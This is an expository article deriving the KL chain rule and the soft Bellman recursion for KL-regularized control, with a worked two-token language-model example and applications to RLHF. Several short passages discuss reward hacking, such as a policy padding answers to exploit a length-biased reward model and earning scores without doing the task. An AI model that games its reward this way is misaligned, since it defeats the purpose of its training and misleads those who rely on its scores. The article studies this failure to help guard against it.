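# KL-regularized sequential control: the soft Bellman recursion and the total KL budget

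## Background: acting in steps while staying close to a base policy

KL-regularized sequential control is the problem of choosing actions over many steps to collect reward, with a penalty for departing from a given way of behaving, called the *base policy*. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. One example is a robot that should reach a target without straying much from its natural motion. Another is a language model being trained to score better on some task while still writing roughly as it did before. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the penalty back to dialogue agents built well before large language models became popular, and reports that most implementations still used it as of 2026.

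### States, actions and trajectories

At each step, an agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number, often zero) and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, plus chance, the setting is a *Markov decision process*. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that one can always meet this condition by enlarging the state to include the whole history.

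One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the full sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*, written τ. Its probability is a product:

p(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Training changes the agent's π factors but not the environment's p factors. Because every episode is sure to end, we can add up its rewards without the discount factor that many textbooks use to shrink later rewards.

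A language model fits this scheme. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt together with all tokens so far, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended. A special end token closes the episode. The reward is zero until that last step, where it equals the score of the finished response. A trajectory is then one complete response, and its probability is the product of its token probabilities, because the environment adds no randomness once the prompt is fixed.

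One can also treat the whole response as a single action, and *From r to Q* (2024) presents this framing alongside the token-level one. Both describe the same model, but only the token-level framing lets us see where in a response the model departs from its base policy, which is why the step-by-step theory matters for language models.

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) states that transitions stay deterministic when a model uses a tool, as long as the tool introduces no randomness. For example, when a model calls a calculator, the output is added to the text and the next state is still certain. If the model instead calls a web search whose results change from hour to hour, the same query can lead to different next states.

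### KL divergence, with a coin

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of how much likelier P makes them than Q does.

Suppose the base policy is a fair coin and the new policy is a coin that shows heads 90% of the time. Heads is 1.8 times as likely under the new policy, and the natural log of 1.8 is 0.588. Tails is one fifth as likely, and the natural log of one fifth is −1.609. The KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is the average of these logs, weighted by how often the new coin shows each side, which is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368. The unit is the *nat* because the logs are natural. With base-2 logs, the divergence would be 0.531 bits, since one nat is about 1.44 bits.

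Shlens (2014), in *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory*, interprets KL divergence in terms of repeated trials. Suppose we toss the new coin many times, count the heads and tails, and compute the probability that the base coin would produce those counts. In the long run, this probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−KL) with each toss. For the coin above, the factor is about 0.69, so the probability becomes very small over many tosses. A fair coin gives ninety heads in a hundred tosses with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. If the divergence were one nat per toss, the factor would be 1/e, or about 0.37.

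For trajectories, it will be more useful to read KL divergence as a measure of how narrowly an agent selects among the base policy's outcomes. Suppose an agent produces only some of those outcomes, in their old proportions. Its KL divergence from the base policy is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the base policy gave to the outcomes it kept. A divergence of 1 nat lets the agent restrict itself to the 37% of outcomes it likes best. Restricting itself to the best 10% takes 2.3 nats, and to the best 1%, 4.6 nats.

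The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over tosses of the fair coin instead gives 0.511 nats rather than 0.368. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* explains the asymmetry in terms of surprise: KL(P‖Q) is the extra surprise that someone who expects Q should experience, on average, when outcomes follow P. An event that is common under P but nearly impossible under Q surprises that person greatly and often, while the absence of an event that is likely under Q but never happens under P causes no comparable surprise.

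In KL-regularized control, the new policy is the first argument of the KL divergence and the base policy is the second, an order that machine-learning writers call the reverse KL. For example, if the base coin is fair and the new coin has two heads, the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If the base coin has two heads and the new coin is fair, the divergence is infinite, because the new coin lands tails half the time and tails has probability zero under the base coin, which makes the ratio inside the logarithm infinite. An agent can therefore stop taking some of the base policy's actions and keep the divergence finite, as long as it keeps at least one, but the divergence becomes infinite if it gives any probability to an action the base policy never takes.

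For language models, the divergence is rarely infinite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, observes that they usually give every token in the vocabulary some probability, though the probability of a particular long sequence can be astronomically small. If the base model would write each token of a hundred-token response with probability one half, it produces the whole response less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. A new model that always produces this response has a divergence of about 69 nats from the base model, which is large but finite. Because the logarithm turns extreme rarity into a moderate number, KL remains usable as a safeguard in such cases, but a moderate limit on it can still allow responses that the base model would almost never produce.

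### The objective, and why anyone adds the charge

Write π₀ for the base policy. In language-model training it is usually a frozen earlier version of the same model, and many papers call it the reference policy. The agent's objective is

J(π) = (expected total reward under π) − β × KL(p_π ‖ p_π₀),

where p_π and p_π₀ are the distributions over whole trajectories that the two policies produce. The divergence in this formula is the *total KL*. The *per-step KL* is the divergence between the two policies' action distributions at a single state.

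The coefficient β is the *KL price*, the reward an agent gives up for each nat of KL divergence. Papers also call it the penalty coefficient or the temperature. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes how the best policy changes with β. As β grows, the best policy moves closer to the base policy, and as β falls to zero, it concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the base policy can produce. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten gives β = 0.1 the same effect that β = 0.01 had before.

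Papers write the KL penalty in two ways. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) subtracts one log ratio for the complete summary, while *Advantage Matching* (2026) subtracts a running sum of log ratios, one for each step. Without discounting, the two forms give the same total penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues also gave two reasons for the KL penalty, which later work has mostly repeated. They had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a *reward model* to predict which summary people would prefer, and then trained a language model to score well on the reward model. The reward model is a proxy for human preferences, and its scores are unreliable outside the range of summaries it learned from. One reason they gave for the KL penalty is that it keeps the language model from producing outputs too different from those the reward model was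 trained on.

*From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example of what happens when a policy isn't kept close to its base policy. Annotators often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy learns to pad its answers. Lambert's examples of more severe training failures include repeated text, sudden switches of language and runs of special characters.

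An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) fits this first reason. It compares two ways of weakening the KL penalty over successive rounds of training. One lowers β each round and keeps the original base policy, while the other keeps β fixed and replaces the base policy with the latest trained one. If each round converges, both methods have the same optimum. Lowering β did better than leaving it fixed, but replacing the base policy did better still. The paper offers a plausible conjecture about the cause, which is that replacing the base policy keeps training near a region where the reward model has already proved good.

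Staying close to the base policy is only as useful as the base policy is good, so the word "reliable" in the definition of the reference policy in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training with automatically checked answers, shows that a small KL divergence limits how much the probability of reward hacking (earning the score without doing the task) can *change*. The probability is small only if the base policy rarely hacks. The KL penalty also does not depend on which responses are correct. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control "a last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a faulty reward can pull the policy but does not correct the reward.

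The other reason for the KL penalty is stability. Stiennon and colleagues noted that it rewards variety, which deters the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The evidence on stability is more mixed. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With one training objective, a sufficiently strong KL penalty kept the run stable. With another, the reward crashed to zero around step 900 despite a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.001). The paper suggests that the penalty may restrain the average departure from the base policy but not the few individual updates that do the damage. It tested only that one coefficient and acknowledges that a larger one might have delayed or prevented the crash.

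Some recent work drops the KL penalty. The *Wasserstein* paper cites two efforts from 2025 that trained models to reason in long chains of steps with no explicit KL term, one of which argued that moving far from the initial model does no harm if it improves reasoning. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) writes the objective with the penalty and then sets β to zero. This makes some sense where a program can check the answer, since the reward then depends less on the model producing familiar outputs. Even with β at zero, the trained model still has some total KL, measured in nats, from the initial model.

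### A two-token example

A language model with only two tokens, "a" and "b", is enough to illustrate the theory. Every response is two tokens long. The base model writes "a" first with probability 0.2 and "b" with probability 0.8. After "a", it writes "a" again with probability 0.5. The response "aa" has reward 1 and every other response has reward 0, so the second token doesn't affect the reward when the first is "b".

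The base model thus succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its KL penalty is zero, so its objective is 0.1 for any β. A model that always wrote "aa" would always succeed, and its KL divergence from the base model would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, because it keeps only a tenth of the base model's outcomes. Its objective would be 1 − 2.3 = −1.3 at β = 1, much worse than the base model's, and 0.77 at β = 0.1, much better. The two objectives are equal at β ≈ 0.39. At each of these values of β, some model that writes "aa" more often than the base model, but not always, does better than both.

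The KL divergence of 2.3 nats is measured over whole responses, but the model picks tokens one at a time, and "a" is unlikely as the first token but has probability one half as the second. How does the divergence over a trajectory add up from what the policy does at each step, and how should an agent penalized for it act at each step? And if someone reports that training moved a model by a total of 2.3 nats, or 69, how strongly has training selected for reward, and how much good or harm could that much selection do?

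## Why the KL of a whole trajectory is the sum of its steps

The total KL compares two distributions over whole trajectories, and there are usually far too many trajectories to list. We can instead compute it one step at a time, because the total KL equals the sum of the per-step KLs, each averaged over the states that the new policy visits. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves it for an agent that holds a multi-turn conversation and is penalized for departing from a base policy.

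### The proof

Both policies start from the same distribution over states and act in the same environment. Write out the probability that each one gives to the same trajectory τ:

p_π(τ) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

p_π₀(τ) = p(s₀) × π₀(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π₀(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Divide the top line by the bottom one. The starting term p(s₀) cancels, and so does every environment term, which leaves only the policies:

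p_π(τ) / p_π₀(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) / π₀(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × …

Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

ln( p_π(τ) / p_π₀(τ) ) = Σₜ ln( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ).

Now average both sides over trajectories drawn from the new policy π. The left side becomes the total KL, by definition. On the right, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on one another, so we can take the steps separately. At step t, hold the state sₜ fixed and average over the action, which the new policy draws from π(·|sₜ). That average is the per-step KL at sₜ. Then average over the states that the new policy reaches at step t:

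KL(p_π ‖ p_π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ) ], with sₜ drawn by running π.

The equality is exact, however far the policy is from the reference policy. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016), a robotics paper, contains the same cancellation for controllers with Gaussian actions and dynamics.

The new policy affects each term in two ways, by choosing the action at sₜ and by determining, through its earlier actions, how often sₜ occurs. A large departure in a rare state therefore adds little to the total. If the new policy reaches a state once in a thousand episodes and departs there by 1 nat, the total rises by 0.001 nats. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a case like this to prove that no limit on the total can guarantee a limit on the worst single state, which is one argument for capping each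 step as well.

If the base policy comes first in the divergence, the average is over the states that the base policy visits. *TeamTR* (2026), which trains teams of language models, uses this order. It sums token KLs along messages sampled from the policy before the update and calls the result the reverse KL, a name most papers use for the opposite order. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone which policy's states an average covers.

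### The two-token model, step by step

In the two-token example, the base model writes "a" first with probability 0.2 and then "a" again with probability 0.5. Suppose a trained model writes "a" first with probability 0.911, and then "a" again with probability 0.988. After "b" it behaves just as the base model does. (These are the best probabilities at a KL price of about 0.23, by the soft Bellman recursion.)

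The per-step KL for the first token is

0.911 × ln(0.911/0.2) + 0.089 × ln(0.089/0.8) = 1.186 nats.

For the second token, after "a", it is

0.988 × ln(0.988/0.5) + 0.012 × ln(0.012/0.5) = 0.627 nats.

The trained model reaches this state 91.1% of the time, and the KL after "b" is zero, so the second token adds 0.911 × 0.627 = 0.572 nats on average. The total is 1.186 + 0.572 = 1.758 nats.

Calculating the KL directly on whole strings gives the same result. The trained model generates "aa" with probability 0.911 × 0.988 = 0.9, nine times the base model's 0.1. Every other string is one ninth as likely as under the base model. The KL is then 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.758 nats.

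Averaging over the base model's states instead would give the wrong total. The base model starts with "a" only 20% of the time, so the second token's KL would come out as 0.125 nats and the total as 1.312 nats.

The chain rule also helps when there are too many strings to enumerate, as with any real language model. The usual method is to sample responses from the trained model and average their log ratios. In the two-token model each sample then gives either +2.197 or −2.197, so an unlucky batch can produce a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, sample the response but compute the KL of each next-token distribution exactly. A sample that starts with "a" then gives 1.186 + 0.627 = 1.813, and one that starts with "b" gives 1.186. Both methods average to 1.758, but the standard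 deviation of one sample falls from 1.32 to 0.18. They prove that the variance of their estimate is never higher than that of the usual one, and it was the most stable of the estimates they compared on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

### Random length, memory and unequal environments

Real responses have no fixed length, but the identity still holds. Amini and colleagues treat the end token as an absorbing state: once a model has written it, the model can write nothing else. Both policies then do the same thing with certainty at every later step, so those steps add zero to the sum. The decision to stop counts as an action like any other, so a model that learns to pad its answers adds a little KL at each step. Suppose a base model stops after each token with probability 0.1, a trained model stops with probability 0.01, and they agree on everything else. Each decision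 adds 0.071 nats, and the trained model makes 100 of them on average, so the total KL is 7.1 nats.

The lemma also holds for steps of any size. In Lang and colleagues' main setting, one action is a whole turn of a conversation, and the user's replies belong to the environment, so their probabilities cancel. The same lemma applies when one action is one token. *TeamTR* shows that the KL of a message is the expected sum of its token KLs.

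The proof also holds for policies with memory, which can depend on more than the current state, because any distribution over sequences factors into the probability of each item given everything before it. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) writes policies in this form, as π(aₜ|xₜ), where xₜ is the full history. The per-step KL is then an average over histories. The base policy may ignore part of the history that the new policy uses. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated robot's base policy receives only information about the robot's joints, while the new policy also receives the target's location.

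The identity fails when the two policies act in different environments. If the base policy's trajectories come from a simulator and the new policy's from the real world, the environment terms no longer cancel. In *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which compares two decision processes with different dynamics, the ratio of transition probabilities stays inside the logarithm. The total KL is then the sum of the per-step policy KLs plus a nonnegative term for the environments. A robot could follow the same policy in the simulator and on a real floor, with a per-step policy KL of zero, and still have a large total KL because the real floor is more slippery. Different starting-state distributions also add a term. For two Markov chains (processes that move at random with no one choosing actions), each started from its long-run distribution,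 *Policy evaluation from a single path* (2022) gives the KL over n steps as the KL between the starting distributions plus n times the average KL between the transitions.

### When only the final output counts

Sometimes nobody cares how the agent arrived at its output. Call the output X and the hidden intermediate steps Z. Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply the chain rule once more to get

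KL over (X, Z) = KL over X + average KL between the two distributions of Z given X.

The last term can't be negative, so the sum over all steps is an upper bound on the KL between outputs. The two are equal only if, given an output, both policies assign the same probability to each route that could have led to it.

Suppose a reader sees only the second token of the two-token model, and the base model writes "a" half the time after "b", as it does after "a". The visible token is then "a" with probability 0.5 under the base model and 0.944 under the trained one, which gives a KL of 0.479 nats. The other 1.279 nats of the total come from the first token. Similarly, a language model that reasons at length before a short answer can have a large total KL because it reasons in a new style, even if its answers have hardly changed.

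Sanokowski and colleagues need the bound for robot controllers that start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. Many routes lead to the same action, and summing their probabilities is generally intractable, while the probability of a single route is easy to compute. Masked diffusion language models raise the same difficulty, since they start with a blanked-out text and can reach the same finished text by filling in the blanks in many different orders. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) trains the policy that picks the order, and it penalizes the KL over whole filling-in trajectories in the expectation that the KL between finished texts will fall too. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, because, as Sanokowski and colleagues point out, an update can lower an upper bound of this kind without lowering the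 quantity it bounds.

### Discounting

Many reinforcement-learning papers multiply both the reward and the per-step KL at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The discounted sum is a good penalty, but it is not the KL between the two trajectory distributions. That KL depends only on each trajectory's probability under the two policies, which γ does not change. In the two-token model with γ = 0.5, the discounted sum is 1.186 + 0.5 × 0.572 = 1.472 nats, while the total KL is 1.758 nats.

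The gap between the total KL and the discounted sum can be infinite. If a policy departs from the reference policy by 0.01 nats at every step of a task that never ends, its total KL is infinite, because an observer who saw enough steps could eventually tell the two policies apart with certainty. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is only 1 nat.

In an appendix, Tirumala and colleagues derive the discounted objective from a KL between trajectory distributions. They start with the expected discounted reward minus the undiscounted KL, then factor the two distributions as in the proof above. This should leave a plain sum of log ratios, but in their next line each log ratio is multiplied by γᵗ. The factorization doesn't produce that factor, so the step fails for any γ below 1 unless the policies differ only at the first step. The error invalidates the derivation, but its effect is limited because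 the paper's main text starts from the discounted objective and the algorithms optimize it directly.

The two objectives also lead to different behaviour. If rewards are discounted and the KL isn't, the effective KL coefficient at step t is β/γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, it is 2.7 times higher at step 100 than at the start, which pushes the agent back toward its base policy late in the episode. Discounting both keeps the coefficient constant.

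The discounted sum can be read as the KL between trajectories that stop at random. If each episode continues after every step with probability γ, whatever the agent does, then the agent takes step t with probability γᵗ, and the expected sum of per-step KLs up to the stopping time is the discounted sum. Sanokowski and colleagues use this construction to turn a discounted objective into a single KL over randomly stopped trajectories. In the two-token example, half the episodes would stop after one token, with a KL of 1.186 nats, and half would run to the end, with a total of 1.758 nats, so the average is 1.472 nats. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence*, give the corresponding result for continuous time and say that their discounted penalty is not the KL between endless trajectories. If the real episodes don't stop early, the discounted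 sum understates the KL between complete trajectories.

### Other ways to measure the departure

The proof relied on the logarithm to turn a product into a sum, and on the plain average to separate the steps. Other common measures lack one or both. Three of them are

- total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event;
- the chi-squared divergence, Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1;
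- the Rényi divergence of order α, ln( Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1), which approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1.

In the two-token model, only KL adds up. The column for the second token is already averaged over the trained model's states.

| Measure | First token | Second token | Sum | Whole strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.186 | 0.572 | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| Total variation | 0.711 | 0.444 | 1.156 | 0.800 |
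| Chi-squared | 3.160 | 0.867 | 4.028 | 7.111 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.426 | 0.609 | 2.035 | 2.093 |

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke et al., 2019) shows that for total variation, the sum over steps is only an upper bound. Here that sum exceeds 1, the largest value total variation can take. The bound gets worse as responses get longer. Li and colleagues consider a response of 4,096 tokens where the KL at each token is at most 0.0001 nats. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which is 0.007 per token. Adding that up over the tokens before the last one gives about 29, which is useless as a bound because it is far above 1. Adding up the KLs first gives 0.41 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation to 0.45. So even when the goal is to bound total variation, it is better to add up the KLs and convert at the end.

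Chi-squared divergence involves a product over steps, whereas KL involves a sum. It equals the exponential of the order-2 Rényi divergence, minus one, and *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) estimates it for trajectories by multiplying one term per step. The factors depend on one another through the states, so multiplying their separate averages does not give the average of their product. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) notes that computing the Rényi divergence exactly in a random environment requires a model of that environment. It proves a bound that doesn't require a model, but calls the bound "typically ultraconservative" and uses estimates instead.

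Rényi divergence does add up across steps when the steps are independent under both policies. Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, give an example where the steps are dependent and additivity fails badly. The base policy tosses a fair coin at every step. The new policy does the same in most episodes, but in a fraction s of them it produces heads every time. With s = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the KL is about 69 nats, and it keeps growing in proportion to the episode's length. The Rényi divergence of order one half levels off at 0.105 nats. Used as a penalty, it would be tiny for an agent that follows the base policy in nine episodes out of ten and a fixed script in the rest.

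The chain rule is so characteristic of KL that a version of it is a key axiom in *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026). Every true statement about KL distances between certain random processes follows from the paper's axioms. The paper adapts the approach to Rényi divergences, so they also have some rule for combining steps, but it isn't the plain average that makes KL convenient for control.

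### Continuous time

The state of a robot or a chemical plant changes continuously, and control theorists describe its motion as a drift plus random noise of strength σ. The drift is how fast and in what direction the state tends to move. It is f₀ under the base policy, and the controller changes it to f.

Cut time into short intervals of length dt. Over one interval the state's change is approximately Gaussian, with mean f·dt under the new policy, f₀·dt under the base policy, and variance σ²·dt under both. Local KLs between Gaussians have simple formulas, which *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026) also exploits to add up the KL along a chain of Gaussian steps. For equal variances, the KL is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance:

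(f − f₀)²·dt² / (2σ²·dt) = ½ ((f − f₀)/σ)²·dt.

Adding up the intervals and letting them shrink gives

total KL = ½ E[ ∫ ((f − f₀)/σ)² dt ],

with the average again over the new policy's trajectories. Girsanov's theorem, a result about how the probabilities of noisy paths change when the drift changes, makes this limit rigorous. If the control simply adds a push u to the drift, the total KL is half the accumulated squared push, measured in units of the noise. A steady push of 1 for 10 seconds, with noise of strength 1, costs 5 nats. With half the noise it costs 20, because a push stands out more clearly against a quieter background. The trajectory here records only states, so the whole KL comes from the change in how the state moves, the same kind of term that broke the identity when two environments differed.

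Kim and Sreenath apply the identity to multidimensional control problems, replacing division by σ with a matrix inverse. They add the trajectory KL to an ordinary control cost and show that this only adds a quadratic term to the cost per unit of time, so the standard methods of solving backward from the end still work. The reference motion can come from a passive system, an existing controller or a model learned from recorded data, even if the new controller can't reproduce it exactly.

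Kim and Sreenath's theorem requires that both processes have the same noise, that the noise reaches every dimension of the state, and that the control changes only the drift. It also requires a technical condition that keeps the drift difference from growing too large. Their theorem does not apply to a standard model of a vehicle, where random forces disturb the velocity but not the position directly, so the noise matrix has no inverse. Other versions of Girsanov's theorem cover this case if the control acts only where there is noise.

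A controller that changes the noise itself causes a more serious problem, because the total KL grows without limit as the time intervals shrink. Suppose it raises the noise by 10% and leaves the drift alone. Each interval then adds about 0.0097 nats, no matter how short it is, so one second adds 9.7 nats when cut into a thousand intervals and 9,700 when cut into a million. An observer with perfect instruments could tell the two noise levels apart from any stretch of the trajectory, however brief.

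## The soft Bellman recursion, derived and worked through

Because the total KL is a sum over steps, an agent penalized for it receives a reward minus a KL penalty at each step. We can therefore solve the problem backward from the end, by finding the best last move, then the best move before it given what follows, and so on. Ordinary dynamic programming also works backward, but it takes a maximum over actions at each step. With a KL penalty, a log of averaged exponentials replaces the maximum.

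### One step: exponential tilting

Suppose an agent makes a single choice. Option x has score f(x), and the base policy picks it with probability π₀(x). The agent wants the distribution π that maximizes

E_π[f(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

The answer is exponential tilting. Multiply each base probability by exp(f(x)/β), then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(f(x)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[exp(f(x)/β)].

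To prove it, take logs and solve for the score:

f(x) = β ln Z + β ln( π*(x)/π₀(x) ).

Now put this expression for f(x) into the objective. The terms in ln π₀ cancel, which leaves

E_π[f(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique best choice. The best achievable value is

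β ln Z = β ln E_π₀[exp(f(x)/β)].

The same line also shows that choosing any other distribution loses β times its KL from π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states all three facts as one lemma.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, which shows why the answer is an exponential. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one option to another can't improve the objective, so every option must have the same score after subtracting β times its log ratio. If one option's score is β higher than another's, its log ratio must be 1 higher, so its odds against the other option are e times what they were under the reference distribution.

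### Many steps: working backward

The *soft value* V(s) is the best achievable future reward minus the future KL charge, starting from state s. The *soft action value* Q(s,a) is the same quantity after the agent has taken action a in state s. When the episode ends, V is zero. Before that,

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)], where s′ is the next state,

V(s) = β ln E_π₀[exp(Q(s,a)/β)],

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β ).

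This is the soft Bellman recursion, which *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a classical result and credits to Ziebart and colleagues (2008).

The proof uses the one-step lemma repeatedly. At the last step, the agent faces a one-step problem with the reward as the score. Now take an earlier state s, and suppose we already know the soft value of every state that might come next. The agent's choice at s affects which state comes next, but not what it can achieve from there. The most it can get from s is therefore the largest value of

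E_π[Q(s,a)] − β KL( π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s) ),

and this is a one-step problem with Q as the score. The argument needs the chain rule, because it requires the charge at s to depend only on how the agent acts at s.

V includes the KL penalties at the current state and all later states, while Q includes only the later ones. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) leave the current penalty out of their regularized Q because it depends on the whole distribution over actions, not on which action the agent takes. The log of averaged exponentials accounts for this penalty when we compute V from Q.

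Most other ways of averaging would not fit into a recursion like this. In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) show that the average must give the same result whether we apply it in stages or all at once, and that adding a fixed reward to every outcome must raise the average by exactly that reward. Among averages that transform the outcomes, take the mean and undo the transformation, only the log-exponential family meets both conditions, with the plain mean as a limiting case. The square-root average, for example, fails the second condition. For outcomes of 0 and 4 it is 1, but if we add 5 to both outcomes it becomes 6.85 instead of 6. An agent that averaged this way would have to remember how much reward it had already collected.

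### The two-token model, solved

In the two-token model, only "aa" earns a reward. The base model writes the first "a" with probability 0.2 and then the second with probability 0.5. Setting exp(1/β) = 81 gives a KL coefficient β of about 0.228.

Start with the second token. After "a", writing "a" again has a soft action value of 1 and writing "b" has 0, so

V(after "a") = β ln(0.5 × 81 + 0.5 × 1) = β ln 41 = 0.845.

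The tilted policy writes "a" with probability 40.5/41 = 0.988. After "b", no reward is possible, so V is zero and the model keeps its base probabilities.

Now the first token. Its two options have soft action values of 0.845 and 0, whose exponentials after division by β are 41 and 1. So

V(start) = β ln(0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 1) = β ln 9 = 0.5.

The model writes "a" first with probability 8.2/9 = 0.911, and it succeeds with probability 0.911 × 0.988 = 0.9. The per-step KLs computed earlier for these probabilities total 1.758 nats. With a KL coefficient of 0.228, the penalty is 0.228 × 1.758 = 0.4, so V(start) = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

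After "a", the model's expected reward is 0.988, but its soft value is 0.845. The difference of 0.143 is the KL penalty for favouring "a" at the second token. An agent that ignored this penalty and valued the first "a" at 0.988 would write it too often, with probability 0.950 instead of 0.911. The objective would fall only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.497, because the two policies are still close.

### Why tilting step by step tilts the whole trajectory

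We could also treat each complete response as a single option and apply the one-step lemma once. When the environment is deterministic, this gives the same policy as the recursion. To see why, multiply the optimal action probabilities along a trajectory:

p*(τ) = p₀(τ) × exp( Σₜ (Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ))/β ),

where p₀(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the base policy. With a deterministic environment, Q(sₜ,aₜ) is the reward at step t plus V(sₜ₊₁), since only one next state is possible. The exponent is then a sum of terms rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the last V is zero. If R(τ) is the total reward,

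p*(τ) = p₀(τ) × exp( (R(τ) − V(s₀))/β ).

This is exponential tilting of whole trajectories by total reward. In the two-token model, it multiplies the probability of "aa" by 81 relative to every other string. The odds of "aa" rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, which gives a success rate of 0.9 without a token-by-token calculation. If the next state is random given the current state and action, Q contains an average of V over the possible next states, and the cancellation fails unless V is the same at all of them.

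Rearranging the formula gives a statement about every single trajectory, and not only about averages:

R(τ) − β ln( p*(τ)/p₀(τ) ) = V(s₀).

The optimal model produces "aa" nine times as often as the base model does. The reward for "aa" is 1, and its KL penalty is β ln 9 = 0.5. Every other string has reward 0 and is one ninth as likely as under the base model, so its penalty is −0.5. Reward minus penalty is therefore 0.5 for every string. If this difference varies across a trained model's responses to one prompt, the model has not reached the optimum for that prompt. Zhang turns this into a training method that adjusts the model until the log ratios fit the rewards.

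The telescoping also lets us compute a soft value without the recursion. As Zhou and colleagues point out, in a deterministic environment

V(s) = β ln E_π₀[ exp(remaining reward/β) ],

where the average is over base-policy continuations from s. We can therefore estimate V by sampling from the base policy alone. The difficulty is that a few lucky samples can dominate the average. At β = 0.1, a success has a weight of about 22,000 and a failure has a weight of 1. If the base policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the soft value is 0.116, but nine times out of ten a batch of 1,000 samples contains no success at all, and the estimate is then exactly zero.

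### What any other policy loses

V(s₀) is by definition the largest possible value of the objective, so

V(s₀) = (expected total reward under π*) − β × KL(p_π* ‖ p_π₀).

Every other policy falls short by β times its own total KL from the optimum:

V(s₀) − J(π) = β × KL(p_π ‖ p_π*).

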